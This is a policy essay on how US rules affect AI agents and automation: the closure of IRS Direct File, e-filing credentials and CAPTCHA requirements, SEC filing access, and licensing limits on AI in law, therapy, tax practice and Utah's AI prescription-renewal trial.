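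Fortune (2024) reports that the Treasury had hoped for 100,000 users in the trial. The IRS accepted 140,803 returns. For the 2025 season, Direct File covered 25 states and started importing wages from the forms employers send in, a first step towards a pre-filled return. The IRS accepted 296,531 Direct File returns that year. According to TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), the agency rejected 12% of the returns people submitted through the service, down from 27% in the trial.

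The Trump administration was already closing Direct File. In mid-March 2025, halfway through the filing season, the team received an order to stop development. Moynihan (2026) writes in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?* that Sam Corcos, an official from Elon Musk's government efficiency drive, decided to end the service after meeting with representatives of the tax industry.

In May a House committee put a provision to abolish Direct File in the year's main tax bill (Shaw, 2025, *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit's Lobbying Surge*). The law that Congress passed in July instead gave the Treasury $15 million to study a replacement. In August the head of the IRS called Direct File "gone", according to a news report on the website of Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The study came out on 2 October with an announcement that the IRS would suspend the service.

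The study's justification for closing the service was its high cost and low use in 2025. Most of that evidence did not exist in March, when work stopped.

### The industry's case

The industry's motives don't determine whether its arguments are sound, and some are stronger than its critics acknowledge. David Ransom, a lobbyist for a coalition that includes Intuit and H&R Block, told NOTUS, a political news site, that Direct File was "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized."

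The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) puts the cost of Direct File's 2025 season at $41 million or more, or $138 per accepted return, and calls this "orders of magnitude higher than projected". However, the projections were for a service with millions of users.

| Returns | Annual cost | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|
| 297,000 (actual, 2025 season) | $41 million | $138 |
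| 5 million (forecast) | $64–78 million | $13–16 |
| 10 million (forecast) | $104–121 million | $10–12 |
| 25 million (forecast) | $221–249 million | $9–10 |

The forecasts amount to a fixed cost of $25 million to $35 million a year, plus about $8 for each return. At 297,000 returns, that would be between $92 and $127 a return, so the actual cost of $138 was somewhat above forecast. The IRS also didn't count the time of lawyers and other support staff. Still, the $138 mainly reflects how few people used Direct File. Merici Vinton, a former deputy head of the service, told Nextgov/FCW that the government had "killed" it "before hitting scale". By coincidence, Intuit collects almost the same amount, about $136, for an average TurboTax return.

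Supporters' estimates need just as much care. In an April 2026 Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Richard Blumenthal said Direct File could save $11 billion a year in fees and time, while Elizabeth Warren put the savings at $23 billion. Warren seems to have added the $12 billion in extra tax credits that Blumenthal mentioned separately. Those credits would help the families who received them, but other taxpayers would fund them. Both estimates are also for a fully developed service with far more users than Direct File ever had.

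Low uptake is a stronger argument against Direct File. Fewer than 1% of the 32 million eligible taxpayers filed through it in 2025. Free File attracted 2.7 million people in its first season, 2003, or about 3.5% of the roughly 78 million who were eligible. Of the 751,000 people who registered for Direct File in 2025, 59% never submitted a return through it. Senator Mike Crapo, who opposes the service, told the Senate that this showed poor performance. Some of those people found out they didn't qualify, but nobody knows how many, because the IRS didn't survey people who gave up. The excellent user ratings that supporters quote may be too favorable for the same reason, since in the first season the IRS surveyed only people who had submitted a return.

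Direct File's managers blamed its low use on a lack of publicity and on confusion after news outlets reported in February 2025 that the government had already closed it. Only 19% of taxpayers in a 2024 survey had heard of it. A fifth of the people who received a finished return through ReadyReturn used it, which suggests that sending people a finished return works much better than waiting for them to find a website.

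The Treasury also cites a 2023 survey by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, as evidence of limited interest. MITRE asked 1,000 taxpayers which of three free options they would choose if they had a simple return: 48% would stay with their current software, 37% wanted the IRS to pre-fill the return, and 15% chose Direct File. A slight majority therefore wanted one of the two government services. When MITRE described a complicated return, for which the current software cost $80, 70% chose Direct File, which suggests that many people prefer their current software but not enough to pay $80 for it.

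Intuit's main objection in principle is that a tax collector should not prepare the tax bill. The IRS has a stronger incentive to collect what it is owed than to look for deductions. Warren answered in the Senate that Direct File users prepared their own returns, just as TurboTax users do, which was largely true of Direct File as it existed. The objection is stronger against pre-filled returns, because the agency proposes a number and many people will accept it. The $1,700 errors in Goodman and colleagues' study show the kind of mistake they could accept.

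But private firms have a conflict of interest too. Former Intuit employees told ProPublica that TurboTax asked customers to pay only when they were well into their returns, because by then most would rather pay than start again. The government would reduce its own conflict by publishing the formula and making the draft easy to correct, but it is harder to see what would reduce Intuit's.

In the 2025 season, the Treasury counts 98 million households or individuals who could have used Free File, a free private option, but only 2.7 million (2.8%) did. If low uptake is a reason to end Direct File after two years, it seems an even stronger reason to end Free File after more than twenty. The industry says that firms also prepare more than 25 million free returns a year outside the scheme, but the IRS has no data to verify this. Volunteers at libraries and community centres prepared another 2.8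 million. Intuit's new $15 product, described earlier, strengthens the industry's position for anyone who hears of it, but an intermediary can promise a cheap product while a public alternative is under consideration and withdraw it later.

Ransom's last word, "unauthorized", is partly fair. Congress had paid for a study, and the IRS built a service without a law that specifically created one. That also meant the next administration could stop the service on its own authority. In *Reviving Direct File*, Smith and Zucker (2026), who worked on the project, blame its short life on its slow start. Discussions began in 2021, but the service didn't open until 2024, which left too little time to win users who would fight for it.

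### How much did the lobbying matter?

American disclosure law does not require lobbyists to divide their spending by subject, as Fortune (2023) points out, so no one outside the firms knows how much they spent lobbying on free filing. Fortune counted $39.3 million spent since 2006 by groups that lobbied on free filing and other matters, including $25.6 million by Intuit, $9.6 million by H&R Block and about $3 million by the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform. JBizNews' *How a free tax filing system from the government went from 296,000* (2026) gives a much higher figure, over $103 million since 2003 for Intuit and H&R Block. The extra years can't plausibly explain such a gap, so the two counts must include different things.

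Journalists often ignore this problem. The Nation, for example, describes all $3.8 million that Intuit spent on lobbying in 2025 as an effort to abolish Direct File.

Intuit spent just over $3.5 million on lobbying in 2022, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, when Direct File was only a proposal. It spent $3.72 million in 2024, when the service opened, and $3.8 million in 2025, when it closed. That increase of less than 10% can't explain why the industry lost under President Biden and won a year later under President Trump, and the obvious difference is the party in power.

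Intuit also donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Warren calls the later closure of Direct File corruption. The timing fits her account, but Republicans had been attacking Direct File since it began. In December 2024, 29 House Republicans asked Trump to end the service on his first day. The American Prospect, citing the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that they had received a total of $1.8 million from opponents of Direct File over their careers. That is about $62,000 each, which seems too little to change the mind of a politician who liked Direct File. The money may have gone to people who already agreed with the donors, as Ansolabehere and colleagues found with contributions generally.

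Anti-tax groups object for their own reasons. They distrust the IRS and don't want it to have a larger role in people's lives. Some may also suspect that painless filing makes taxes easier to raise. Grover Norquist, who leads Americans for Tax Reform, warned years ago that "big spenders" wanted to "socialize all tax preparation". NTUF, the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union, opposed Direct File as inefficient and a conflict of interest. These groups would probably have fought Direct File even if Intuit had never existed, though perhaps with less money and attention.

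Moynihan makes the best case that the industry mattered. Other digital services that the Biden administration improved, such as passport renewal and the application for student aid, survived under Trump, and no powerful industry was trying to stop them. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate the industry's influence from a general dislike of the tax office, since few people have an ideological objection to renewing a passport online.

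The early history makes it easier to separate the industry's influence from party loyalty and ideology. In 2002 the industry defeated a proposal from a Republican president who was cutting taxes, so party loyalty can't explain the result. In 2005 it obtained an income limit on Free File that had little to do with any ideology. Free File also had supporters in both parties. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, sponsored or co-sponsored five bills to write it into law.

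The industry therefore seems to have had most influence when few people were paying attention and the question was technical, such as who could use Free File or what the IRS could spend. Once Direct File became a partisan issue, elections decided whether it survived. A Republican administration had proposed much the same service two decades earlier, so lobbying may still have helped make the issue partisan, but the record can't show how much.

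### The bill to bring it back

In February 2026 Warren and other Democrats introduced a bill to restore Direct File, with the support of about 160 members of Congress. The *Direct File Act of 2026* would write the service into the tax code, and it would ban agreements that restrict government filing services, to keep later administrations from repeating the 2002 promise.

On 15 April, the day tax returns were due, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. That procedure fails if a single senator objects, and Crapo did. On 30 July she offered the proposal in committee as an amendment to another tax bill but did not ask for a vote, according to a transcript from her office. Direct File was still closed in late November 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal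 programmes for Congress, has begun a new review of Free File.

The government has published Direct File's code, so the developer of an AI agent could reuse its tax rules without waiting for Congress. The agent would still need an approved way to file electronically with the IRS. One free option, Free File Fillable Forms, is open to people of any income. It provides electronic versions of the paper forms, which do basic arithmetic but give no guidance, and only about 400,000 people used it in 2025. A capable agent could supply the guidance, making the service similar to Direct File. But the IRS offers the forms in partnership with the same industry group that runs Free File, so tax software firms may have a say in whether an agent can use them.

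## Filing agents and the right to submit documents to government

An AI agent that prepares a correct tax return still has to deliver it to the IRS. TIGTA (2026) reports that the IRS had received about 51.5 million individual returns for the season by the end of February 2026, 99% of them electronically. To file electronically, an ordinary person has to go through a business that the IRS has approved, however good the agent is.

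### How a firm gets in

The main credential is the Electronic Filing Identification Number (EFIN), which the IRS issues to firms. Under current IRS rules (2025), a firm must name the people who own it or run its e-filing. Each must be at least 18 and a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. Lawyers, certified accountants and a few others can give their professional details, while everyone else must provide fingerprints for an FBI check. The IRS may also check whether everyone named has filed and paid their own taxes. Approval can take 45 days, and a firm can't rent, lend or sell its EFIN.

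An individual who prepares returns for money needs a separate Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN). The number identifies the preparer but isn't evidence of skill, because federal law requires no exam or training. The IRS can regulate people who "practice" before the Treasury, but in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that preparing returns doesn't count as practice. The court wrote that "tax-return preparers are not agents", meaning that they have no authority to bind their clients. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) still reminds tax professionals of the distinction. American law therefore lets almost anyone prepare other people's returns for a fee but controls who can submit them.

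Firms that only write tax software don't have to pass the background checks, but their software must pass IRS tests. *The Future of Tax Filing* (Zucker and Given, 2026) describes those tests as a handful of sample returns. The filing system then checks each return's arithmetic and format, but not whether the software's questions led the person to the right credits. Zucker and Given know of no case where the IRS penalised a software firm for inaccuracy. They want Direct File back, which gives them a reason to look for faults in the private firms.

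### Where an agent gets stuck

Suppose the waiter with two jobs asks his personal agent to do his taxes. The agent can read his forms and work out which credits he can claim without anyone's permission, but it runs into trouble when it opens a commercial tax website to file. The IRS's *E-file security, privacy and business standards mandate* has required such sites since 2010 to guard against bulk filing of fraudulent returns. The IRS explains in its FAQ that a site needs an effective challenge, such as a CAPTCHA puzzle, to keep out malicious bots.

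The waiter's agent is filing one honest return, but a puzzle can't distinguish that from mass filing. A site could probably satisfy the IRS with a test that admits agents and still catches mass filing, since the rule doesn't prescribe a technology. But the site's owner decides whether to adopt such a test, and that owner may be selling a rival assistant.

The IRS also runs a Data Authorization and Transfer Service, described in a privacy assessment (IRS, 2025). A taxpayer verifies their identity through the login company ID.me, then lets approved software collect last year's income figure and an identity PIN, which make the IRS less likely to reject the return. An unapproved agent can't connect to the service, but the taxpayer could look up both numbers and type them in.

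The agent's developer could seek approval itself. Luca IQ, an AI tax software company, received permission in 2026 to prepare individual returns and transmit them through its own system, according to *Luca IQ receives IRS approval for federal 1040 e-filing* (Bacudo, 2026). TaxGPT's agent, described in Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, instead operates an accountant's existing tax software through a browser, so the accountant's firm can keep filing as before. Both companies sell to tax firms, so neither helps the waiter do without one.

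A company with at least $10 million in assets can send its own returns to the IRS electronically, but the waiter can't. The agent can print his return for him to sign and mail, which is slow but doesn't require an approved firm.

### What the tax industry's advisers asked for

The Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee (ETAAC) advises Congress and the IRS on electronic filing. Of the 16 members listed in ETAAC's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), nine own or work for businesses that sell tax, accounting or payroll services or software. H&R Block, Jackson Hewitt and Wolters Kluwer each have someone on the committee, and the chair is a senior director of government affairs at the payroll company ADP. Three members work for state tax agencies or their national association. The other four are two tax lawyers, a payroll manager and a former organiser of free tax help. No member comes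 from Intuit or from a developer of general-purpose AI agents.

Of the 18 recommendations in the June 2026 report, the one that matters most for agents would let outside parties "pull" a taxpayer's wage and income records from the IRS on demand. The committee points out that "taxpayers often must manually gather and provide documentation that the IRS already possesses". It argues that direct access would reduce copying errors, speed up refunds and help firms spot stolen identities. These are good reasons, but the complaint about gathering documents is also the main argument for a pre-filled return, which the committee does not recommend.

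The committee wants taxpayers to be able to export the records into "authorized third-party tax software". It also wants a firm that files someone's return to be able to get the records through its EFIN, with fewer separate permissions, and to keep that access if the employee who prepared the return leaves.

If the IRS adopted only the second idea, H&R Block could have a returning customer's forms already loaded, while a new rival would first have to ask for permission. The waiter would save an evening of looking for paperwork, but only if he went back to the same firm. If his own software could pull the same records, which are often enough to work out a simple return, he would need a firm much less. The effect therefore depends heavily on what "authorized" means, which the committee doesn't define.

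Zucker and Given also worry about the software route. They accept that taxpayers should be free to share their data, but they think the existing transfer service repeats the mistake of Free File by giving private firms something valuable without conditions. They would require firms that get access to meet the privacy and security standards that the IRS applies to itself. Agent developers would have to meet them too, which seems reasonable because their software can read a person's whole income.

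As reassurance, the committee says that EFIN holders face background checks and continuing monitoring. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Approved Potentially Ineligible Applicants to be Authorized e-File Providers* (2026) had described failures in those checks a month earlier. Of 138 sampled officials at approved firms, 14 had problems that the IRS had not dealt with. Eight had unfiled returns or unpaid taxes, and in five cases the IRS had not properly reviewed a criminal record. TIGTA estimates from this sample that about 9,700 officials have unresolved problems, with a plausible range of 5,400 to 15,600.

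The committee also wants firms and states to be able to check an EFIN or PTIN in real time, because the numbers a preparer gives them may be stolen or invented. It asked for this in 2020, but the IRS postponed the project for lack of money. Part of the 2026 text still contains a call for action "for 2021". The IRS has since set a tentative launch date of 1 September 2026 for EFIN checks, according to Accounting Today's *IRS making tech changes on APIs, info return e-file*. Real-time checks would mostly hurt thieves, but they would also expose an agent that filed under a borrowed number.

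The committee asks Congress to let the IRS set minimum standards for paid preparers. These could include a background check, training and an annual exam. The committee cites studies that found uncredentialed preparers "routinely prepare inaccurate returns". It also cites $21.9 billion of improper payments in 2023 under a tax credit for low earners, but that figure appears to cover everyone who claimed the credit, including people who did their own taxes, so it is weak evidence of how much harm preparers cause. An exam would burden someone who prepares forty returns each spring more than a chain with a training department. Members of Congress have introduced bills to regulate preparers, but none has become law, according to TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers*.

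Some of the recommendations go against the members' commercial interests. The committee complains that slow fingerprint checks hold back new preparers and so reduce taxpayers' choice. It also wants the IRS to build a portal where small employers could file payroll tax returns without a payroll company. An ADP lobbyist chairs the committee, so this request suggests that protecting incumbents is not its only purpose.

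Another proposal could unintentionally limit the use of agents. The committee would require returns prepared with software to be filed electronically, to save the cost of handling paper, unless the taxpayer lacks internet access, can document a hardship, or has a return that the IRS can't accept that way. The committee seems to have professional preparers in mind, but a broadly worded rule would also end the waiter's only way of using an agent without an approved firm.

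### Payroll companies and securities filers

Access rules can also keep out large incumbents. Payroll companies and similar agents submit 92% of electronic employment tax returns, yet they can't use the IRS service that checks whether a name matches a tax number, because a confidentiality law limits who may see the result. In 2025 the IRS began requiring employers' names and numbers to match its records closely enough to pass an automated test. Payroll companies couldn't run that test beforehand, and the IRS later disabled or deferred the requirement. The National Payroll Reporting Consortium, a trade group, wants Congress to open the matching service to payroll companies, and ETAAC supports the change.

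Public companies file their reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, through its EDGAR system, and many hire a filing agent to do it. Under the old process, shown in a presentation by the reporting-standards group XBRL US (2021), a company typed its EDGAR password into the agent's software, which then logged in as the company.

The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) ended this arrangement, with compliance due by September 2025. Everyone who acts for a company now needs a personal login with a second proof of identity. The company appoints administrators, who can delegate filing to an agent and must confirm once a year that everyone with access is still authorized. A company can connect its software directly if it names two people to manage the connection, or it can use its filing agent's connection.

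The IRS checks whether a firm is fit to file on behalf of the public, while the SEC mostly checks whether a company chose the agent that files for it. Under the SEC's approach, a company could apparently have its own AI agent prepare and submit reports without hiring a filing agent, as long as named people hold the logins and take responsibility for what the AI does.

Filing agents lobbied the SEC on the details. The SEC's *Comments on the Potential Technical Changes to EDGAR Filer Access* lists separate meetings in early 2022 with Toppan Merrill, Donnelley Financial Solutions and Workiva. Workiva files for roughly 2,700 of the 8,700 companies that submitted annual reports in 2022. In its comment letter, Workiva (2023) welcomed better security but objected to an "underlying assumption of human operation" and asked for credentials for systems as well as people. It also opposed notarised paperwork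 for outside administrators and wanted companies to have more than the proposed six months to enrol.

The SEC extended the enrolment period to nine months, but it kept the notarised paperwork and still gives dashboard access only to individuals with their own logins. In this case, an established intermediary pressed the government to allow more automation because its own service already relied on it.

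### Fraud and the four questions

A tax return can claim a refund, and by the end of February 2026 the IRS had paid 36.5 million refunds averaging $3,742. A thief with a list of stolen identities can file before the real taxpayers do, and the false returns may look just like theirs. The IRS also shut down its e-Services system during the 2016 tax season because hackers and identity thieves had broken into its online services, according to Accounting Today's *IRS tests secure transcript technology for tax pros*. An Electronic Filing Identification Number (EFIN) lets the IRS trace a suspicious batch of returns to a firm with named owners and cut that firm off.

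AI agents strengthen this argument because they could produce a thousand plausible tax returns very cheaply. The SEC's lighter approach may not carry over to tax, where a false return can bring the filer a refund. The SEC makes no such payments, although a false company report can still do serious damage.

The EFIN requirement does fairly well on the four-question test for protective rules. The harm is real, H&R Block needs an EFIN just as a newcomer does, and the industry's own advisers complain about the delays. The requirement does worse on performance because the checks concern the owners' tax debts and criminal records. The IRS could therefore reject a flawless agent because its developer's owners were foreign. However, an authorised firm can obtain an EFIN for a foreign business partner and take responsibility for its conduct.

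The committee's data proposal would do badly on the test if only firms with an EFIN had access. Firms that stand to gain helped write the proposal, and access to the records would depend on a past sale, no matter how accurate a rival's software was.

Fraud is a good reason to check anyone who files in bulk, but a weaker reason to make the waiter go through a firm to file a single return. He can already prove who he is through ID.me. If the IRS accepted one return from each verified person, through any software, a thief would need a new verified identity for every false claim. The IRS would have to deal with people whose agents had prepared their returns badly, after losing about a quarter of its staff between January and May 2025. Some taxpayers would still inflate their own refunds after seeing a scheme on social media, but they can already do that through approved software.

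## Licences and the requirement that a human sign

The IRS controls who can send in tax returns, but almost anyone may prepare them. In law and medicine, American states restrict who may do the work itself. Someone who writes a neighbour's will for $50, or tells her which blood pressure pill to take, may be breaking the law even if the will is valid and the pill is the right one.

Legislators wrote most of these licensing rules before software could do the work. Legislators can now ban AI agents from a profession's tasks, require a licensed person to approve what the agents produce, or let agents work alone once they pass a performance test.

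### When software practises a profession

Each state defines legal practice for itself, usually by separating general information from advice about one person's situation. A guide to evicting a tenant is information, but telling a particular landlord that his notice arrived two days late is advice, which normally only a lawyer may sell. States define medicine mainly by acts such as diagnosing, treating and prescribing. Federal tax law reserves only the work of representing clients before the IRS.

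Software can easily go from giving information to giving advice, because users type in their own facts. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that turned a user's answers into wills and leases, was unauthorised practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software, as long as the seller stated clearly that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then set the ruling aside.

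State bars, courts and prosecutors enforce the rules on legal practice, and medical boards enforce the rules on medicine. Some boards now have explicit powers over AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes a state law that forbids AI systems from using words that imply their advice comes from a licensed person. Each forbidden word is a separate violation, and the relevant profession's board can seek an injunction.

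### Boards made up of competitors

Practitioners hold most seats on a typical licensing board. They understand the work better than anyone, but they lose income when the board lets someone new do it.

In North Carolina, salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and others to stop. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for the commission. States may restrict competition without breaking antitrust law, but the court held that a board controlled by active competitors shares that protection only if the state actively supervises it.

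A legislature can still pass the same restriction itself, so the ruling gives a profession a reason to seek a new law rather than rely on its board. But the ruling has already helped one software company, LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online. LegalZoom had been arguing with the North Carolina State Bar since 2008 about whether it was practising law. It filed an antitrust suit a few months after the dental ruling, and the two sides settled that October. The settlement let LegalZoom keep selling documents if a local lawyer reviewed its templates and it told customers that the forms were no substitute for a lawyer. One review could serve thousands of customers, so the cost per customer would be tiny.

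### Bans on AI therapy and AI advice

Illinois has one of the clearest bans on AI therapy. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has forbidden anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapy with a client or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, supported the bill.

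The Illinois act exempts peer support and religious counselling, so an untrained volunteer can still support a desperate person but can't call it therapy. The act includes no test that an AI therapist could pass to qualify to practise. A California bill before the Board of Behavioral Sciences in May 2026 has the same title and a similar aim.

New York's bill S7263 would cover many more professions. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a company that runs a chatbot would be liable if the chatbot gave "substantive" advice that only a licensed person may give. Users could sue for their actual losses, and also for legal costs if the violation was wilful. A company that only licenses its model to the operator would not be liable. Telling users that the chatbot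 isn't human would not be a defence, so the disclaimer that protected legal software in Texas wouldn't work in New York.

The bill's stated purpose is to ensure that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals", according to JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. In support, it cites the American Psychological Association's warning that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. That danger is serious, but the bill also covers interior design, where it hardly arises.

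A New York State Bar Association committee noticed the same problem. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) backs the bill but asks for separate rules for each profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. Those rules would probably still cover lawyers but not interior designers. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues against the bill because it reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

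Under S7263, users suing over a chatbot's advice would apparently have to prove only that the advice was reserved for professionals and cost them money. The bill is less absolute than it sounds, because flawless advice would cause no losses to sue over. But it would still hold software to a stricter standard than people, since a lawyer whose reasonable advice turns out badly usually owes the client nothing.

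A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, StateScoop reports. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate amended it on 26 May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, as the year's session was ending. The bill is still in that committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Nevada and Tennessee have also restricted AI in licensed work, but Dechert notes that New York's proposal is unusual in covering so many professions.

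### The IRS alert on AI

The IRS has taken a milder approach, which relies on professionals to check what AI produces. On 24 June 2026 its Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners, issued an alert on AI. The alert applies existing duties from the Treasury's Circular 230 rules to practitioners' work with AI and creates no new ones. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes its main principle: "Final decisions must always rest with qualified professionals".

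Practitioners must check the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces before a document goes to a client or the IRS. Firms must train staff, vet outside AI tools and document that they have done both. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, the office also wants them to handle client data only with "secure, enterprise-approved AI". These precautions are sensible, but they cost a sole practitioner more per client than they cost a large firm, and a new AI vendor may struggle to pass the vetting.

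The alert's guidance on fees is unusually good for customers. A practitioner who bills for hours that AI saved may be charging an "unconscionable fee", which Circular 230 forbids, and the office wants practitioners to pass the savings on to clients. The warning applies most clearly to hourly bills. It's less clear that a client could object to a flat $250 fee for a return, because the preparer isn't billing for time.

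The alert covers tax practitioners, not taxpayers who do their own returns. So the waiter's personal agent can prepare his return without a professional looking at it, as long as he signs it himself.

Software companies quickly used the alert to market their products. Two weeks after it came out, Stratton (2026), a marketing manager at Intuit, told accountants in *IRS AI oversight is now official* that the company's ProConnect Tax "was built for it". The product reads a client's documents and fills in the return, but "nothing files itself". Thomson Reuters published a similar guide, with a section on how its own AI helps firms meet the IRS standard. Stratton calls keeping a professional in charge the only standard that makes sense for tax practices. But Intuit gets nearly half of its TurboTax revenue from products that don't include an expert. The law allows this because TurboTax customers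 take responsibility for their own returns.

Intuit and Thomson Reuters, two large suppliers of tax AI, sell these products to accountants, so they now have a commercial reason to favour a rule that keeps accountants in charge. Their marketing is not evidence that either company asked for the alert.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah set out to let AI renew some prescriptions without a professional's signature. In January 2026, it waived certain rules for a year-long trial with the startup Doctronic, Fortune (2026) reports. The AI can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew addictive medicines. Doctors were to check its output for the first 250 patients, after which it would have more autonomy.

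The state's AI policy office gave the approval, and the Medical Licensing Board objected. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) recounts that the board wrote to the office on 20 April, recommending that the state suspend the trial and arguing that the board was best placed to judge such programs. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

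National medical groups took the board's side. John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association (AMA), said clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026), with 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Doctors earn money from renewal visits, but Smith's ulcer example is a good objection regardless of who raises it.

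In the state's reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's health record. It weighs the advantages of having the record against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That is a fairer comparison than one with a doctor who examines everyone thoroughly. If doctors approve many renewals after a glance at a pharmacy request, the AI could miss some ulcers and still do no worse than they do.

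Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said that Doctronic had so far been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers found possible weaknesses when someone tried to trick the system.

America's best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing was still in its first phase in November, after ten months, and a licensed practitioner still had to approve every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

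### A licence for the software itself

AI health companies want to work in every state without that signature. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that they are lobbying federal officials for a single national licence, arguing that separate state approvals slow innovation. Their complaint has some basis. State legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that companies facing fifty sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it".

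In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill has not become law.

The Cicero Institute, a conservative policy group, has written a model state law that would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human checking each case. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) also gives a financial reason for a licence. Without one, insurers have no way to pay for an AI service, so a developer has to charge patients directly or sell to existing providers. The developer therefore depends on doctors and hospitals for access to most of the money in American health care, even where no law bans its product.

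According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the model law would give a company a provisional licence for two years and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider. If the state didn't decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would receive it automatically, based on its own sworn statement. No rule could substantially narrow what the AI may do unless two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor agreed, and other licensing boards couldn't restrict reliance on the AI at all.

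These clauses would prevent a repeat of what happened with the North Carolina dental board, but they overcorrect. A regulator that is short of staff for three months would end up licensing a medical service without examining it, and the act would also cap some damages for companies in its trial scheme. Cicero justifies the act partly as protection against the economic interests of existing professions, but it just as plainly serves the economic interests of AI companies.

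Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and both failed. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a separate "board of autonomous medical practice". The American Federation of Teachers, a union that also represents health workers, opposes the model law. In its *Healthcare workers warn*, nurses and doctors argue that the law would weaken patient protections and let software replace clinicians.

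The American Medical Association (AMA) has moved some way towards performance testing but opposes any licence that would make software a doctor. A resolution proposed to the AMA in March 2026 called for it to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing (American Medical Association, 2026). By October, under the AMA's governance framework, AI was to earn clinical authority "through evidence" and keep it through demonstrated performance. According to a footnote, a licence would authorise an AI system for one defined function, not to practise medicine. A month later, the AMA answered "Not AI" in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

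For an AI that only renews prescriptions, the AMA's function licence and Cicero's provider licence might differ little. The difference matters more when something goes wrong, because a state can discipline a doctor and make her explain a decision. Cicero's licence would instead bind a company, and would largely shield the one doctor the company has to appoint as medical director.

Academics have suggested more demanding tests. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, describes a system in which a licensed AI would retake updated tests for each of its skills every year and report how its patients fared. Hospitals could switch it off if its local results fell below a threshold. In a separate Penn LDI discussion, Bergman proposed a federal office to certify autonomous clinical AI, funded by developer fees, as much of the FDA's drug review is. Someone would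 still have to choose the pass mark. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for software that detects sepsis, and admitted that nobody knows.

### What each rule does to the price

Suppose a doctor's time costs $240 an hour and renewing a prescription takes 15 minutes, so each renewal costs $60. Software can do it for $4, including insurance against its mistakes. A check by a doctor takes three minutes and costs $12. A performance test costs the developer $2 million a year. These figures are invented, and the prices below assume that competition keeps fees close to costs.

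| Rule | Calculation | Price of a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI | 15 minutes of a doctor's time | $60 |
| Sign-off after a full review | $4 + $60 | $64 |
| Sign-off after a quick review | $4 + $12 | $16 |
| Performance test, 500,000 renewals a year | $4 + $4 | $8 |
| Performance test, 50,000 renewals a year | $4 + $40 | $44 |

If a doctor must fully review the software's work, the patient pays for the software and then pays the doctor to do all of the work again. A legislature could therefore make a sign-off requirement almost a ban by demanding a thorough enough review. It could also demand so little that a doctor could comply by glancing at the screen for five seconds. PYMNTS reports that many state bills on AI decisions by health insurers require a human sign-off but don't specify how thorough the review must be.

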